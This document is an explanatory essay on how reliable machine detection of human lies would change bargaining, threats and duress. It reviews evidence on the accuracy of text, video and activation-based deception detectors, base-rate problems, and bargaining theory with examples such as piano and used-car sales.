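# How reliable AI detection of human deception would change bargaining and duress

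## What a lie detector would read, and the terms of the question

A lie detector is a system that judges whether a speaker believes what they say. The best known is the polygraph, which records pulse, breathing and sweating during questioning. More recently, researchers have trained machine-learning models to sort written or transcribed statements into honest and deceptive ones. Neither kind is reliable enough to establish what a particular person thinks.

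A reliable lie detector would matter well beyond police work. People haggle assuming the other side doesn't know their limit. They make threats they may not mean, hide savings, and agree to a dangerous person's terms while planning to do something else later. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have studied all of these, mostly without machines in mind, and their work is the best available guide to what would happen if lying stopped working.

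### One sale and one robbery

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and who would like the seller to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000. The $20,000 is his reservation value, meaning the worst price or terms a bargainer would accept rather than walk away. Suppose the seller's reservation value is $15,000. The surplus, or total gain from a deal, is the difference between the two values, which is $5,000. At a price of $16,000, the buyer gets $4,000 of the surplus and the seller gets $1,000. At $19,000, the shares are reversed. Both people would be better off at either price than with no sale, so the price depends on what each thinks the other will accept. The buyer can bluff about his limit because each limit is private information, which one party knows and the other does not.

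The robbery comes from *Reasons and Persons* by the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984). A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. He orders the owner to open the safe where the owner hoards gold, and threatens to shoot the children, one by one, unless he has the gold in five minutes. Giving in and refusing both look like mistakes. If the owner gives in, the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car to the police. If the owner refuses, the robber may shoot one child to show that he is serious.

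The owner could lie by saying that the safe is empty or that there is no second safe. He could also promise to say nothing about the car while intending to report it. Because the robber knows this, he has little reason to accept even a sincere promise. The robber may be hiding his own intentions too. Perhaps he would never shoot a child, or perhaps he means to kill the witnesses whatever he gets.

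In Parfit's example, the owner of a safe escapes by taking a drug that makes him briefly insane, after which neither threats nor torture can make him open it. A lie detector would not prevent this escape, since he really is insane, but it would expose an owner who was only pretending, at least if he had to answer questions. Schelling had already noticed that a person under threat can gain by pretending to be too obstinate or too dim to respond, and that real obstinacy may serve him better.

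### Belief, value and disposition

From here on, a detector is a machine that reads only whether a person believes an assertion. It does not read what the person values or feels, or what the person is disposed to do. People can easily confuse these three things when they speak of a machine that "reads minds".

A lie detector would be a poor guide to the facts because a lie need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as stating to another person something one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. In a Jean-Paul Sartre story discussed in the entry, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade is there, and the guards arrest him. A perfect detector would have flagged the prisoner's statement as a lie, and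 the guards might have searched somewhere else.

A lie detector would pass a false statement if the speaker believed it. In *Social consequences of a real lie detector*, the blogger Milan (2010) gives the example of people who are told that the elevator has arrived. They still look before they step through the doors, and a perfect detector would give them no reason to stop. The economist and novelist David Friedman adds that people who are good at believing what they want to believe would pass, which he thinks could be especially useful to politicians.

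A speaker can also mislead without saying anything they disbelieve. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She replies that the ex has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. Sobel's formal model in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019) also separates lying from deception. It defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false, and deception as behaviour that leaves the listener with worse beliefs than another available message would have. A large bet on a weak poker hand can deceive even though it is not a statement in ordinary language. A lie in Sobel's sense may also fool nobody, as when a servant says "Madam is not at home" out of politeness. The traditional definition does not count this as a lie, because the servant does not expect the visitor to believe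 it, but a detector that checks only whether speakers believe what they say would flag it.

Reservation values are harder to reach, because a detector can get at them only through questions and answers. Suppose the seller of the house knows that the buyer's limit is somewhere between $15,000 and $23,000. She asks whether he would pay $19,000, then $21,000, then $20,000, and three truthful answers (yes, no, yes) narrow the range to $1,000. This works only if the buyer answers and knows his own limit. It can also fail if he has resolved not to budge. Schelling imagines a buyer who would really pay $20,000, and whose seller knows it, but who is "firmly resolved as a tactical matter not to budge above sixteen". This buyer can sincerely say no when asked whether he will pay $19,000. A machine that measured desire directly, without needing an answer, would be a different and much more intrusive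 device.

Dispositions concern later conduct, and the standard example is another of Parfit's. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver would take him home for a large reward, payable on arrival. The stranded man cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying will be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he would not pay. The driver can tell that he would not pay, and leaves him there.

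A transparent agent is someone whose dispositions others always read correctly, while a translucent agent's are read correctly only some of the time. Parfit suggests that "cheap and accurate lie-detector tests" might make many more people transparent. That inference relies on his further assumption that the stranded man knows what he is like and would not think himself trustworthy unless he were. But people sometimes make promises in good faith and then break them. If the stranded man did this, a belief detector would pass his promise because he believed it, and the driver would still go unpaid. How well others can use a detector to predict someone's conduct therefore depends on how well that person can predict it.

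### Threats, commitments and equilibrium

A threat is a declaration that the speaker will do harm unless the other person complies. Sometimes the speaker is simply stating what they would want to do anyway, as when a shop warns that it will match a rival's price cut. Schelling was more interested in threats that the speaker would not want to carry out because doing so would hurt both sides, such as a union's threat of a costly strike over a few cents an hour. A detector would expose a union leader who was bluffing about such a strike, but it would not weaken the threat of a leader who had arranged matters so that the strike really would follow.

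Arranging matters in this way is called commitment, which means being bound, or known to be disposed, to do later what one says now, even if doing so leaves one worse off. Schelling's house buyer, for whom the house is worth $20,000, could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in all. He can truthfully say that he would rather walk away, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale, though Schelling points out that she might still pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The tactic fails if the other side cannot see the commitment. A detector would make the commitment easier to show, so although it would prevent the buyer from bluffing, it could strengthen his bargaining position if he commits himself in advance.

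Promises need commitment as well. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and both may look for a way to bind the prisoner to silence. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who can then blackmail him. A detector would at least let a prisoner show that he sincerely meant to keep quiet, but it would put a prisoner who meant to go to the police in more danger than before.

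People would change their behaviour once a detector arrived, so predicting its effects takes more than imagining the present world without lies. Economists analyse such changes using equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Sobel uses inflated letters of recommendation as an example. If every referee exaggerates and every reader discounts the exaggeration correctly, the letters contain lies but deceive nobody. A detector might make the letters plainer and the readers less suspicious without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates. The large effects should come where listeners cannot already work out the truth.

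Duress is the legal doctrine that can undo a contract, or excuse a crime, when an improper threat caused it. A duress claim depends on why the person signed or acted, so a machine that could check people's accounts of their own reasons would be directly relevant.

### What the answers depend on

A lie detector's effect on bargaining and duress depends mostly on how accurate it is, who holds it, whether the subject may refuse the test, and whether the subject may stay silent.

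Accuracy matters partly because people are poor at spotting lies, according to the research reviewed in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). That research also finds that police experience does not help much and that listeners tend to presume honesty until something makes them suspicious. Machines do better but still make many errors. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) puts the pooled accuracy of systems that judge the wording of statements at 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

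A single accuracy figure doesn't show the error that matters most to honest people, the false positive, in which the detector flags an honest statement as a lie. The number of false positives depends on the base rate, the share of people or statements in a group that are deceptive. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are lies, and an imaginary detector correctly classifies 90% of lies and 90% of honest statements. It flags 45 of the lies and 95 of the 950 honest statements, so about two-thirds of the statements it flags are honest. If half the statements were lies, only one in ten flagged statements would be honest. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector would wrongly flag about one honest statement in the original group. Real systems perform poorly on unbalanced groups. When nine in ten statements were of one kind, the models that Loconte and colleagues examined did worse on average than a rule that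 always guesses the more common kind.

Reading is one-sided when only one party has a detector, and two-sided when each can read the other. In the robbery, a robber with the only detector can find the gold and learn whether the owner plans to talk. If the owner has one too, he can ask whether the robber would really shoot, and whether he would leave the family alive afterwards. The two might then reach a bargain, gold for silence, that neither could otherwise trust. Friedman assumes a cheap detector that almost everyone can use, but he still thinks it would make torture a better way to get information, because the torturer could check the answers.

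A right to refuse the test may protect people less than it seems. Milan expects that a great many people would have to take it or let others conclude they are insincere. This pressure depends on the other conditions, since people can easily explain refusing a test that everybody knows is unreliable, but not a near-perfect one that everybody else has taken.

A person might agree to the test but decline to answer certain questions, leaving the detector no statement to judge. Schelling's remarks on the secret ballot show how secrecy can protect people from coercion: voters cannot prove how they voted, though this also makes it hard for them to sell their votes. A local boss with a detector could get that proof by asking them. A voter who may refuse to answer keeps some protection, provided that the boss does not treat refusal as a confession. In what Sobel calls a disclosure game, speakers can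 withhold information but cannot make false claims, which is very close to a world with a perfect detector and a right to silence. The danger in such a game is unravelling, in which silence comes to be read as bad news and nearly everyone must disclose.

### The kinds of evidence

Tests of a detector measure how often it is right about a particular set of statements. They need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether each statement was a lie, and this is scarce. Loconte and colleagues found that only about one report in eight used tasks that allowed full checking, such as describing an object or recalling a video. More often, researchers told some participants to lie and trusted them to do it, although people mix true memories into invented stories. Real trials and real fake reviews contain more natural lies, but researchers often have to infer who was lying, so tests with more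 realistic lies tend to have less reliable labels.

Formal models, such as Sobel's, show what follows if people have certain aims and information. They are the only way to reason carefully about a detector far better than any that exists, but they cannot show that people would behave as assumed. Experiments can test some of those assumptions by recording how people respond to a detector or its verdicts. One example is the 2025 paper on accusatory AI judgments, which found, according to its title, that people wrongly reject such judgments even when the AI is confident. An accurate verdict may therefore not change anyone's mind. Detectors already in use show what institutions do with weak instruments, and statutes and court cases show what the law would now allow.

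Nobody has observed a society with a reliable detector, so the main claims about one are only as good as their assumptions about accuracy, control, refusal and silence. The nearest historical case may be societies whose members believed in binding oaths, which Friedman suggests researchers study. He writes that the Comanche believed someone who swore falsely in a particular form would die, and that one argument against hearsay in seventeenth-century England was that the person quoted had not been under oath. This is a good idea for research, but the comparison is loose because such an oath works through the speaker's own fear, and a sceptic could swear falsely without anyone finding out.

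## Controlled tests of how well machines detect lies

Most tests of machine lie detection follow the same steps. Researchers collect statements and label each one as honest or deceptive. They convert the words into numbers, sometimes by counting features such as pronouns and sometimes with a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots). They then train a classifier to tell honest statements from deceptive ones, and score it on statements that were not used in training, since it could have memorised those that were. Some newer tests skip the training and ask a chatbot whether the speaker is lying.

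People judge only about 54% of statements correctly, according to a 2006 review by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) uses that figure as the human baseline when testing language models on three well-known collections of lies. These collections show why a detector's accuracy is hard to measure.

### Where the lies come from

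One collection holds 121 video clips of defendants and witnesses in real trials. Its creators labeled statements by the outcome of each case, as deceptive after a guilty verdict and honest after an acquittal or exoneration. If a jury convicted an innocent man, his honest denial was labeled a lie, and a detector that judged it honest would be scored as wrong.

Another dataset holds 1,600 hotel reviews. The honest ones came from travel websites, and paid writers invented the fakes. A classifier can do well on this dataset by learning to tell hotel guests from paid writers, which doesn't help it detect other people's lies. Loconte and colleagues warn that this flaw may inflate scores, and they found that 74 of the 289 reports they examined used the dataset.

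The Miami University Deception Detection Database allows a cleaner comparison because the same people lie and tell the truth in the same task. Eighty people each described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite. The labels are still accurate only if the participants followed instructions.

Miah and colleagues fine-tuned several large language models, giving them further training on labelled examples. The best scored 92% on the hotel reviews, 75% on the trial transcripts and 67% on the Miami statements. Because the scores varied so much, it would be misleading to quote the 92% as the accuracy of AI lie detection in general.

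### The proposed ceiling

In a paper published in October 2026, Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports that span 25 years and describe 6,136 models. They combined the results of 3,653 of these models, covering 97 datasets, and found an average accuracy of 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). This figure assumes equal numbers of honest and deceptive statements.

Only 36 of the reports, or 12.46%, used fully checkable lies, while 110 relied on participants to lie as instructed. In 75 more, researchers used other evidence, such as a verdict or the opinion of human judges, to infer which statements were lies. Accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher with instructed lies that nobody could check than with fully checkable ones, after allowing for other differences between the studies.

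Detectors also do worse on datasets other than the one they were trained on. Researchers had tested only about 24% of the models this way, and performance fell by up to 4.7 points on average. Some earlier studies found much larger drops. For example, a model that could identify false opinions failed on false statements about what people intended to do.

More advanced language technology has helped little. Compared with simple statistical methods, fine-tuned models such as BERT, an early, fairly small language model, scored 3.5 points higher, while large language models, which researchers mostly prompted with a question, scored 1.2 points lower. Older methods that use no AI do about as well. Trained people who score a statement against a checklist of features get about 70%, and interviewers who make lying mentally harder get 71%. Because such different methods give similar results, Loconte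 and colleagues suggest that detection from words has a ceiling of 70 to 75%.

That ceiling describes what researchers have tried so far and is not necessarily a permanent limit. An average over thousands of models is weak evidence about the best possible model. Wrong labels also lower scores. If one label in ten were wrong, a perfect detector would score only 90%. The search for studies ended in March 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. Most of the tests also give the machine a finished statement and don't let it ask questions. The same interviewing research suggests that questions matter a great deal, because ordinary interviews gave 56% and demanding ones gave 71%.

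Loconte and colleagues blame "current research conventions" and call for a large shared collection of lies to train a general model. Two of these researchers have since started building such a collection with others. Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*. They looked for 134 datasets and found 46 online. They wrote to 82 authors for the rest; eleven replied and three sent data. The archive has 41 datasets and 387,995 statements, a big improvement on the scattered files that came before. But more than half of the datasets have labels that nobody can verify, and 95.5% of the statements are in English. More data of this kind might produce a detector that works better across topics, but it would do little to show whether the detector was right.

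The true figure for reading belief could also be lower than 70%. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to write arguments for a given claim and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, whether or not the claim was true, which is very close to what a detector in the strict sense has to judge. Simple classifiers, fine-tuned models and chatbots all scored near chance. The researchers conclude that earlier successes came largely from quirks of particular datasets, such as differences in style that happened to correlate with the labels.

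This is strong evidence against a general signature of lying in written text, but weaker evidence about lies in a negotiation or an interrogation. Someone arguing for an assigned claim, a familiar school exercise, has no secret to protect and no invented story to keep straight, unlike a person who falsely says that his safe is empty.

### Asking a chatbot

Chatbots do about as well as people when researchers ask them who is lying. In tests by Miah and colleagues on the Miami transcripts, GPT-4o and two smaller models scored between 55% and 57%, even when given labelled examples. The models' explanations suggest that they scored no higher because they treated vagueness as a sign of lying. One model described 16 of the Miami statements as vague and classified them all as deceptive, but people are often vague when they talk about their friends, and 11 of those statements were honest.

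A larger problem is that chatbots tend to favour one answer, and which one depends on the situation. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) report twelve studies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. It did best on statements about friends, with 57.7% correct, and judged 71.7% of those statements to be true. When it judged interviews with people suspected of cheating, it called more than three-quarters of them liars. In *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*, a university news report on the research, Higley (2025) writes that in one study the model was right about 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the honest statements. That is barely better than accusing people at random. Because the model accused nearly everybody, its accuracy fell to 15.9% in a set of interviews with a realistic share of liars, where most people were honest and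 human judges manage more than 70%.

The wording of the request can also change how often chatbots judge statements to be true. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four chatbots the principles of seven psychological theories of lying. The chatbots made 39,200 judgments on 700 statements and got 54.6% of them right. They judged 88.1% of statements true when given a theory that stresses how honest people usually are, but only 32.2% when given one based on looking for checkable details. Accuracy varied much less, from 50.9% to 58.8% across the theories. Letting the chatbots look up passages from the original research made no difference to accuracy.

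Velutharambath and colleagues found a similar effect with much simpler changes. Given a short prompt, the chatbots mostly answered "honest". Smaller models shifted towards "lie" when the prompt told them to reason step by step, while larger models tended to answer "honest" whatever the prompt. So whoever writes the prompt can change how many people a model labels as liars without making it any better at telling who is lying, and an employer or a police force could do this by accident.

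Most of the chatbots in these tests are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. They have improved at least somewhat on one task. In August 2026 ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, then a leading model, picked out the lie from pairs of Miami statements 69.2% of the time. This is not directly comparable with the 55 to 57% above, because choosing between two statements is easier than judging one alone.

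### Video and voice

Tests with video and sound have so far produced results no better than tests with words, although many people expect a liar's face or voice to give them away. Miah and colleagues gave the Miami recordings to models that can process video or audio, which scored between 49% and 53% without further training. One model described a woman in a trial clip as calm, with few hand movements, although human annotators had recorded complex hand movements in the same clip.

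A smaller network trained on the trial clips did much better on them, scoring 83% with words, voice and video together. Miah and colleagues suggest that unrehearsed courtroom lies show in the face more than the scripted Miami ones. But the labels came from verdicts, so the network may have partly learned what convicted defendants look like, which is a worrying skill and a different one from detecting lies.

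Performance on unfamiliar material is the better test. In a contest run by Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026) and described in *SVC 2026*, 18 teams trained systems on clips from courtrooms, laboratories and a television show, and the systems were then tested on material from elsewhere. The winners got 71.35% right. The runners-up got 57.62%, and their system's other scores show that it detected very few of the lies. The winning team converted facial movements into written descriptions and gave these to a language model. That approach may be promising, but one good contest result is weak evidence.

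Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results for *DecepGPT*, a system trained on video and voice. It scored between 61% and 73% on datasets it had trained on, and averaged 60.1% on those it had not. They also collected clips from four countries' versions of the game show *To Tell the Truth*, in which one contestant has a certain job and two others pretend to have it. The system averaged 62.6% when it trained and tested on clips from the same country, and 57.7% when the countries differed. Two-thirds of the contestants are impostors, so a rule that called everybody a liar would have scored about 67%.

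Group conversation seems harder still. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) tests models on recorded social interactions and lets them answer "neutral" as well as "true" or "false". On claims that were in fact true or false, the best commercial model got 39.4% right. Older systems built for lie detection scored below 12% because they answered "neutral" nearly every time.

### Reading feelings in the Miami transcripts

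*Lie detection and language models*, by the blogger Philosophy bear (2026), reports the best result on the Miami database. Philosophy bear fed the transcripts to Ministral-3-8B, a small language model not trained as a chatbot, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Rather than asking a chatbot questions, Philosophy bear used a simple statistical technique to find patterns in the activations that went with lying. One classifier covered statements of liking and another covered statements of dislike, and each was tested on statements held back from its training.

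One method classified 238 of 318 single statements correctly (74.8%). That is around the proposed ceiling, but other methods have done much worse on the same database.

| Method | Material | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers, in Philosophy bear | Video | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o with labelled examples, in Miah and colleagues | Transcripts | 55.7% |
| DecepGPT, in Huang and colleagues | Video and voice | 61.3% |
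| Best fine-tuned large language model, in Miah and colleagues | Transcripts | 66.6% |
| Classifier on activations, in Philosophy bear | Transcripts | 74.8% |

The researchers divided the data in different ways, so small gaps in the table mean little. But the gap between 55.7% and 74.8% is large enough to suggest that a language model's activations can hold information that a chatbot fails to use when asked directly.

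Accuracy rose to 87.4% when the classifier compared two statements by the same person, one honest and one not, and picked the one more likely to be a lie. Some of this gain comes from choosing between two statements instead of judging one. If the classifier's scores for lies and for honest statements form two bell curves of equal width, a classifier that is right 74.8% of the time on single statements should pick the lie from a pair about 83% of the time, even if the two statements come from strangers. The remaining few points may come from having a baseline for how the person normally talks, but with only 159 pairs they could also be due to chance.

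When the classifier also used the same speaker's other pair of statements, with their correct labels, it got 149 of 158 pairs right, or 94.3%. Philosophy bear calls this result provisional because information about the answers may have leaked into the training. The idea is still realistic, because an investigator can often find a suspect's earlier statements and check which were true, or get the suspect to make statements that can be checked.

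Philosophy bear concludes that the classifier picked up how speakers felt about the person they were describing, not whether they were lying. A speaker who secretly likes the person is honest if she says she likes him and lying if she says she dislikes him. A classifier that detects liking can therefore catch lies both among speakers who claim to like the person and among those who claim to dislike him, as long as it has each speaker's claim as an input. Its signs of honesty in one group should be signs of lying in the other, whereas a general sign of lying would be the same in both.

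The data fit the first account better. The pattern that separated honest from false praise was unrelated, or slightly opposite, to the one that separated honest from false criticism. If feelings fully explained the results, the two patterns should be clearly opposite, so this account may be incomplete. Having so few speakers also makes the patterns hard to measure precisely.

If Philosophy bear is right, the method would be little use to a robber who wants to know whether there is a second safe, because the owner's feelings do not establish that. It could be more useful to someone selling a house, who might learn how much a buyer likes it by listening to him talk about the kitchen and garden for a few minutes, without asking about price. A right to refuse questions about his limit would then protect the buyer less than it seems to, because he would also have to stop talking about the house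 or learn to talk about it without enthusiasm.

It remains a guess that this result would carry over to bargaining. Philosophy bear tested only feelings about acquaintances and provided labelled examples from the same exercise for training. Liking a house also doesn't mean being willing to pay $20,000 for it. But machines may become good at reading attitudes well before they become good at reading beliefs, and people who worry only about lie detectors could miss this.

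### What "reliable" would have to mean

In most of these tests, speakers were not trying to beat a particular machine. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that deliberate evasion could reduce a detector's accuracy from 78% to about chance.

Even without evasion, a detector's accuracy figure overstates its usefulness when liars are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people are lying, and a detector is right 74.4% of the time about liars and honest people alike. It catches about 7 of the liars but also flags about 253 of the 990 honest people, so only about 3% of those it flags are lying. Anyone screening a large, mostly honest workforce for a few spies faces this problem. The detector is slightly more useful for clearing people, since the share of liars falls from 1% to about 0.3% among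 those it passes.

A detector with 99% accuracy would catch about 10 liars and flag about 10 honest people. Only about half of its accusations would be correct, even though it would be far more accurate than any detector in the tests above. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag about one honest person, and roughly nine in ten accusations would be correct. To be reliable for this kind of search, a detector needs a false positive rate well below the share of liars in the group.

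Long conversations require a more accurate detector. Suppose an honest person makes 50 statements in a negotiation, and the detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one. The chance of at least one false accusation is about 40%. With a 0.1% error rate, it is about 5%. Repeating the test would help only if the errors were independent, and they might well not be. If a machine misclassifies someone's nervous way of speaking as lying, it will probably do so again.

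It would also be difficult to prove that a detector was this good. To be 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than one honest statement in a thousand, a researcher would need to test it on about 3,000 correctly labeled honest statements and find no errors. The Miami database has 160 honest statements, so even a perfect score on it would only show that the false positive rate was probably below 2%. The shortage of verified lies and truths therefore makes a very good detector harder to evaluate as well as harder to build.

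A detector's flags are more likely to be right in bargaining, because bluffing is common. If half of all buyers who say "I can't go any higher" are bluffing, and a detector is right 74.4% of the time about bluffers and honest buyers alike, then about 74% of the buyers it flags are bluffing. A seller whose buyer is flagged has good reason to hold out a little longer. If she is wrong, she may lose a sale, whereas a kidnapper who wrongly decides that his prisoner plans to go to the police may kill him. A detector accurate enough for bargaining could therefore be far too inaccurate to rely on when someone's life is at stake.

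## Bargaining models: when private values can be read

Economists have long studied what bargainers lose by hiding their limits from each other. Their models show fairly clearly how much a perfect detector would add to the total gains from trade and who would get the money.

### Why some good deals fail

Suppose a woman owns a second-hand piano that a man might buy. Her cost, the least she would accept, could be anything from $0 to $1,000, with every amount equally likely. The same is true of his value, the most he would pay. Each knows their own figure but only the range of the other's. Economists often use this setup, with a range of 0 to 1 instead of $0 to $1,000.

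If the two traded whenever he valued the piano more than she did, the average surplus would be $167, or one-sixth of the range. That average includes a surplus of zero for the half of all pairs who have no deal to make.

Now suppose she names one price, which he can take or leave. A higher price earns her more from each sale but makes a sale less likely, and her best choice is halfway between what the piano is worth to her and $1,000. If it is worth $400 to her, she asks $700. A man who values it at $600 walks away, although both would have gained from a sale at $500. Averaged over all possible pairs, she expects to gain $83 and he expects $42, so a quarter of the possible surplus is lost.

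Other ways of haggling can reduce this loss, but none can remove it. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this for one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible item. If both take part voluntarily and no outsider adds money, no procedure will produce a sale every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent and that their ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worth making.

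The reason is that getting people to report honestly costs money. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) explain this in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* with a scheme that does make people honest. A referee asks the buyer and the seller for their figures. If the buyer's figure is higher, he pays the seller's figure and she receives his, with the referee covering the difference. Neither can get a better price by lying, because each one's price depends only on what the other reports. But if she reports $400 and he reports $600, he pays $400, she receives $600, and the referee loses $200. On average the referee loses $167 per pair, which is as much as the whole surplus. An entry fee would not cover this loss, because a buyer who thinks the piano is nearly worthless expects to gain almost nothing and would refuse to pay the fee.

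Without a subsidy, the best procedure yields an average surplus of $141 (9/64 of the range), or 84% of what is possible. They can achieve this by each writing down a price and trading at the midpoint if his is higher. In the most efficient equilibrium, she writes $250 plus two-thirds of her cost, and he writes $83 plus two-thirds of his value. If her cost is $400 and his value is $600, she writes $517 and he writes $483, so they don't trade. They trade only if he values the piano at least $250 more than she does.

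Real people might not stick to this. In 7 cases out of 32, the written prices show that both would gain from a deal the rules forbid. The woman who wrote $517 and the man who wrote $483 can work out each other's true figures, and they would be tempted to start again. But if they had expected a second chance, they would have written different prices. Ordinary haggling may therefore yield less than $141.

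The theorem depends on people being able to misrepresent their figure. A perfect detector would prevent this, at least for anyone who answers questions.

### Who gets the surplus

Suppose the woman has a detector, the man does not, and he has to answer her questions. She learns, for example, that he would pay at most $600, and asks for $600, or a dollar less to make sure he accepts. They now trade whenever there is anything to gain, so the average surplus rises from $125 to $167. She gets all of it, so her expected gain doubles from $83 to $167, while his falls from $42 to nothing. Half of her extra gain comes from sales that used to fail, and the other half is money he used to gain.

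If each can read the other's private value and they split the surplus equally, each expects $83. That is twice what he expected when she named the price without a detector, and the same as she expected then.

| Arrangement | Seller expects | Buyer expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller names one price, no detector | $83 (1/12) | $42 (1/24) | $125 (1/8) |
| Best procedure with hidden values | $70 (9/128) | $70 (9/128) | $141 (9/64) |
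| Seller reads buyer and names the price | $167 (1/6) | $0 | $167 (1/6) |
| Each reads the other, equal split | $83 (1/12) | $83 (1/12) | $167 (1/6) |

The equal split is an assumption. Two people who know each other's limits must still agree on a price, and either could hold out for more. Some evidence suggests that people like to meet in the middle. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues studied more than 25 million eBay listings on which buyers and sellers exchanged offers, and found that people often proposed to split the difference. But they were splitting the difference between two offers, which may both have been bluffs, rather than between their actual limits. People in stronger bargaining positions also typically got better results.

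A detector is much less useful to someone who cannot influence the price. Suppose only the man has one, and the woman still names a single price that she will not change. He learns that her cost is $400, which he could have worked out from the price anyway, but he must still pay $700 or leave. To profit from reading her, he has to be able to make an offer that she must take seriously. Large employers and landlords often set the terms already, so they would have the most to gain from a detector.

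The same pattern appears beyond simple sales. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies models of monopoly pricing, insurance contracts and policy negotiations in which one side can adjust the terms after learning about the other. The person with private information is worst off when the other side learns all of it, because the other side can then take all of that person's surplus.

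This could also undo some of the gain in efficiency. If going to see the piano takes $20 worth of the man's time, he will go if he expects to gain $42 but not if he expects to gain nothing. The sale then fails before the seller can question him. A seller with a detector might have to promise to leave buyers some of the gain from the sale, and they would have to believe her.

A third party might hold the detector instead. Zhang (2017), in *Resolving Informational Inefficiencies In Bilateral Trade*, considers a broker, such as an estate agent, who knows something about both sides. A broker who knows both values exactly can buy at the seller's cost and resell at the buyer's value, so every worthwhile sale goes through and the broker keeps the whole $167. A broker who knows less has to leave more of that gain to the buyer and seller. Zhang shows that imperfect information can still be enough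 for fully efficient trade, for instance when the broker knows only which part of the range each value lies in. This is encouraging for the use of a mediocre detector, but the broker in that example has coarse information that is always right, whereas a detector might give precise readings that are often wrong.

### How large the losses are

The piano example might overstate or understate how much surplus is usually lost when values are hidden. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure for trading with hidden values secures at least half of the surplus available with full information, however the values are distributed. In some cases it secures barely more than half. Perfect reading could therefore at most double the surplus from the best procedure, although it could improve more on ordinary haggling.

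The proportion of the possible surplus that is lost tends to be largest when the possible surplus is small. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found this by comparing cases in which the seller's likely costs were higher or lower. He also showed that if the median buyer values an item more than the median seller does, a fixed price between the two medians secures at least half of the possible surplus. For the piano, a fixed price of $500 would give an average surplus of $125, the same as letting the woman choose the price, and would divide it equally between buyer and seller.

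Competition reduces the inefficiency even more. Ausubel and colleagues report that doubling the number of buyers and sellers in a market cuts it to roughly a quarter. If the buyer's value is certain to exceed the seller's cost, a fixed price can secure every sale. A detector would then add nothing to the total gains from trade beyond what a fixed price achieves, and could mainly shift money between buyer and seller. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to people however much money they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and find that fully efficient trade is sometimes possible even when values are hidden.

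The argument that a detector would make bargaining more efficient is therefore strongest for one-off deals between two people who are unsure whether they should trade. Selling a house or settling a lawsuit may be such a deal, but buying groceries is not.

### Evidence from used cars

Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, tested the theory on about 265,000 negotiations over used cars in the American wholesale trade. An auction house first takes bids for each car. If the highest bid is below the seller's secret minimum, the seller and the highest bidder exchange offers, starting from the auction price. Larsen used the bids to estimate what the cars were worth to buyers. He used sellers' reactions to the auction price to put upper and lower bounds on what the cars were worth to sellers.

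About 35% of negotiations over cars sold by dealers failed. Larsen estimates that in 48.5% to 63.6% of those failures, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The lost surplus averaged $422 to $1,139 per negotiation, or 17% to 23% of what was available.

The theorem explains very little of this loss. Even the best procedure would have lost only $9 to $59 per negotiation because of hidden values. That is under 3%, compared with 16% in the piano example. The loss is smaller here because most sellers valued their cars well below what buyers would pay, so there was much less doubt about whether a deal was worthwhile. Larsen warns that the textbook example, with its two identical ranges, may be a poor guide to real markets.

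A detector might recover more than $59. The rest of the loss comes from how people bargain, which may involve inefficient habits or a badly designed exchange of offers. Larsen points out that these problems also stem from hidden information, and that many might disappear if both sides knew everything. If bargainers couldn't bluff about their limits, they would have less reason to make an extreme offer and wait.

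But people can recover some of the loss without a detector. Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, found that the best mediators in used-car negotiations were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst. The best mediators got people to agree faster and did not push them to keep arguing. Larsen also cites laboratory experiments in which people who could talk to each other did better than the theoretical maximum, perhaps because people are less willing or able to pretend than the theory assumes.

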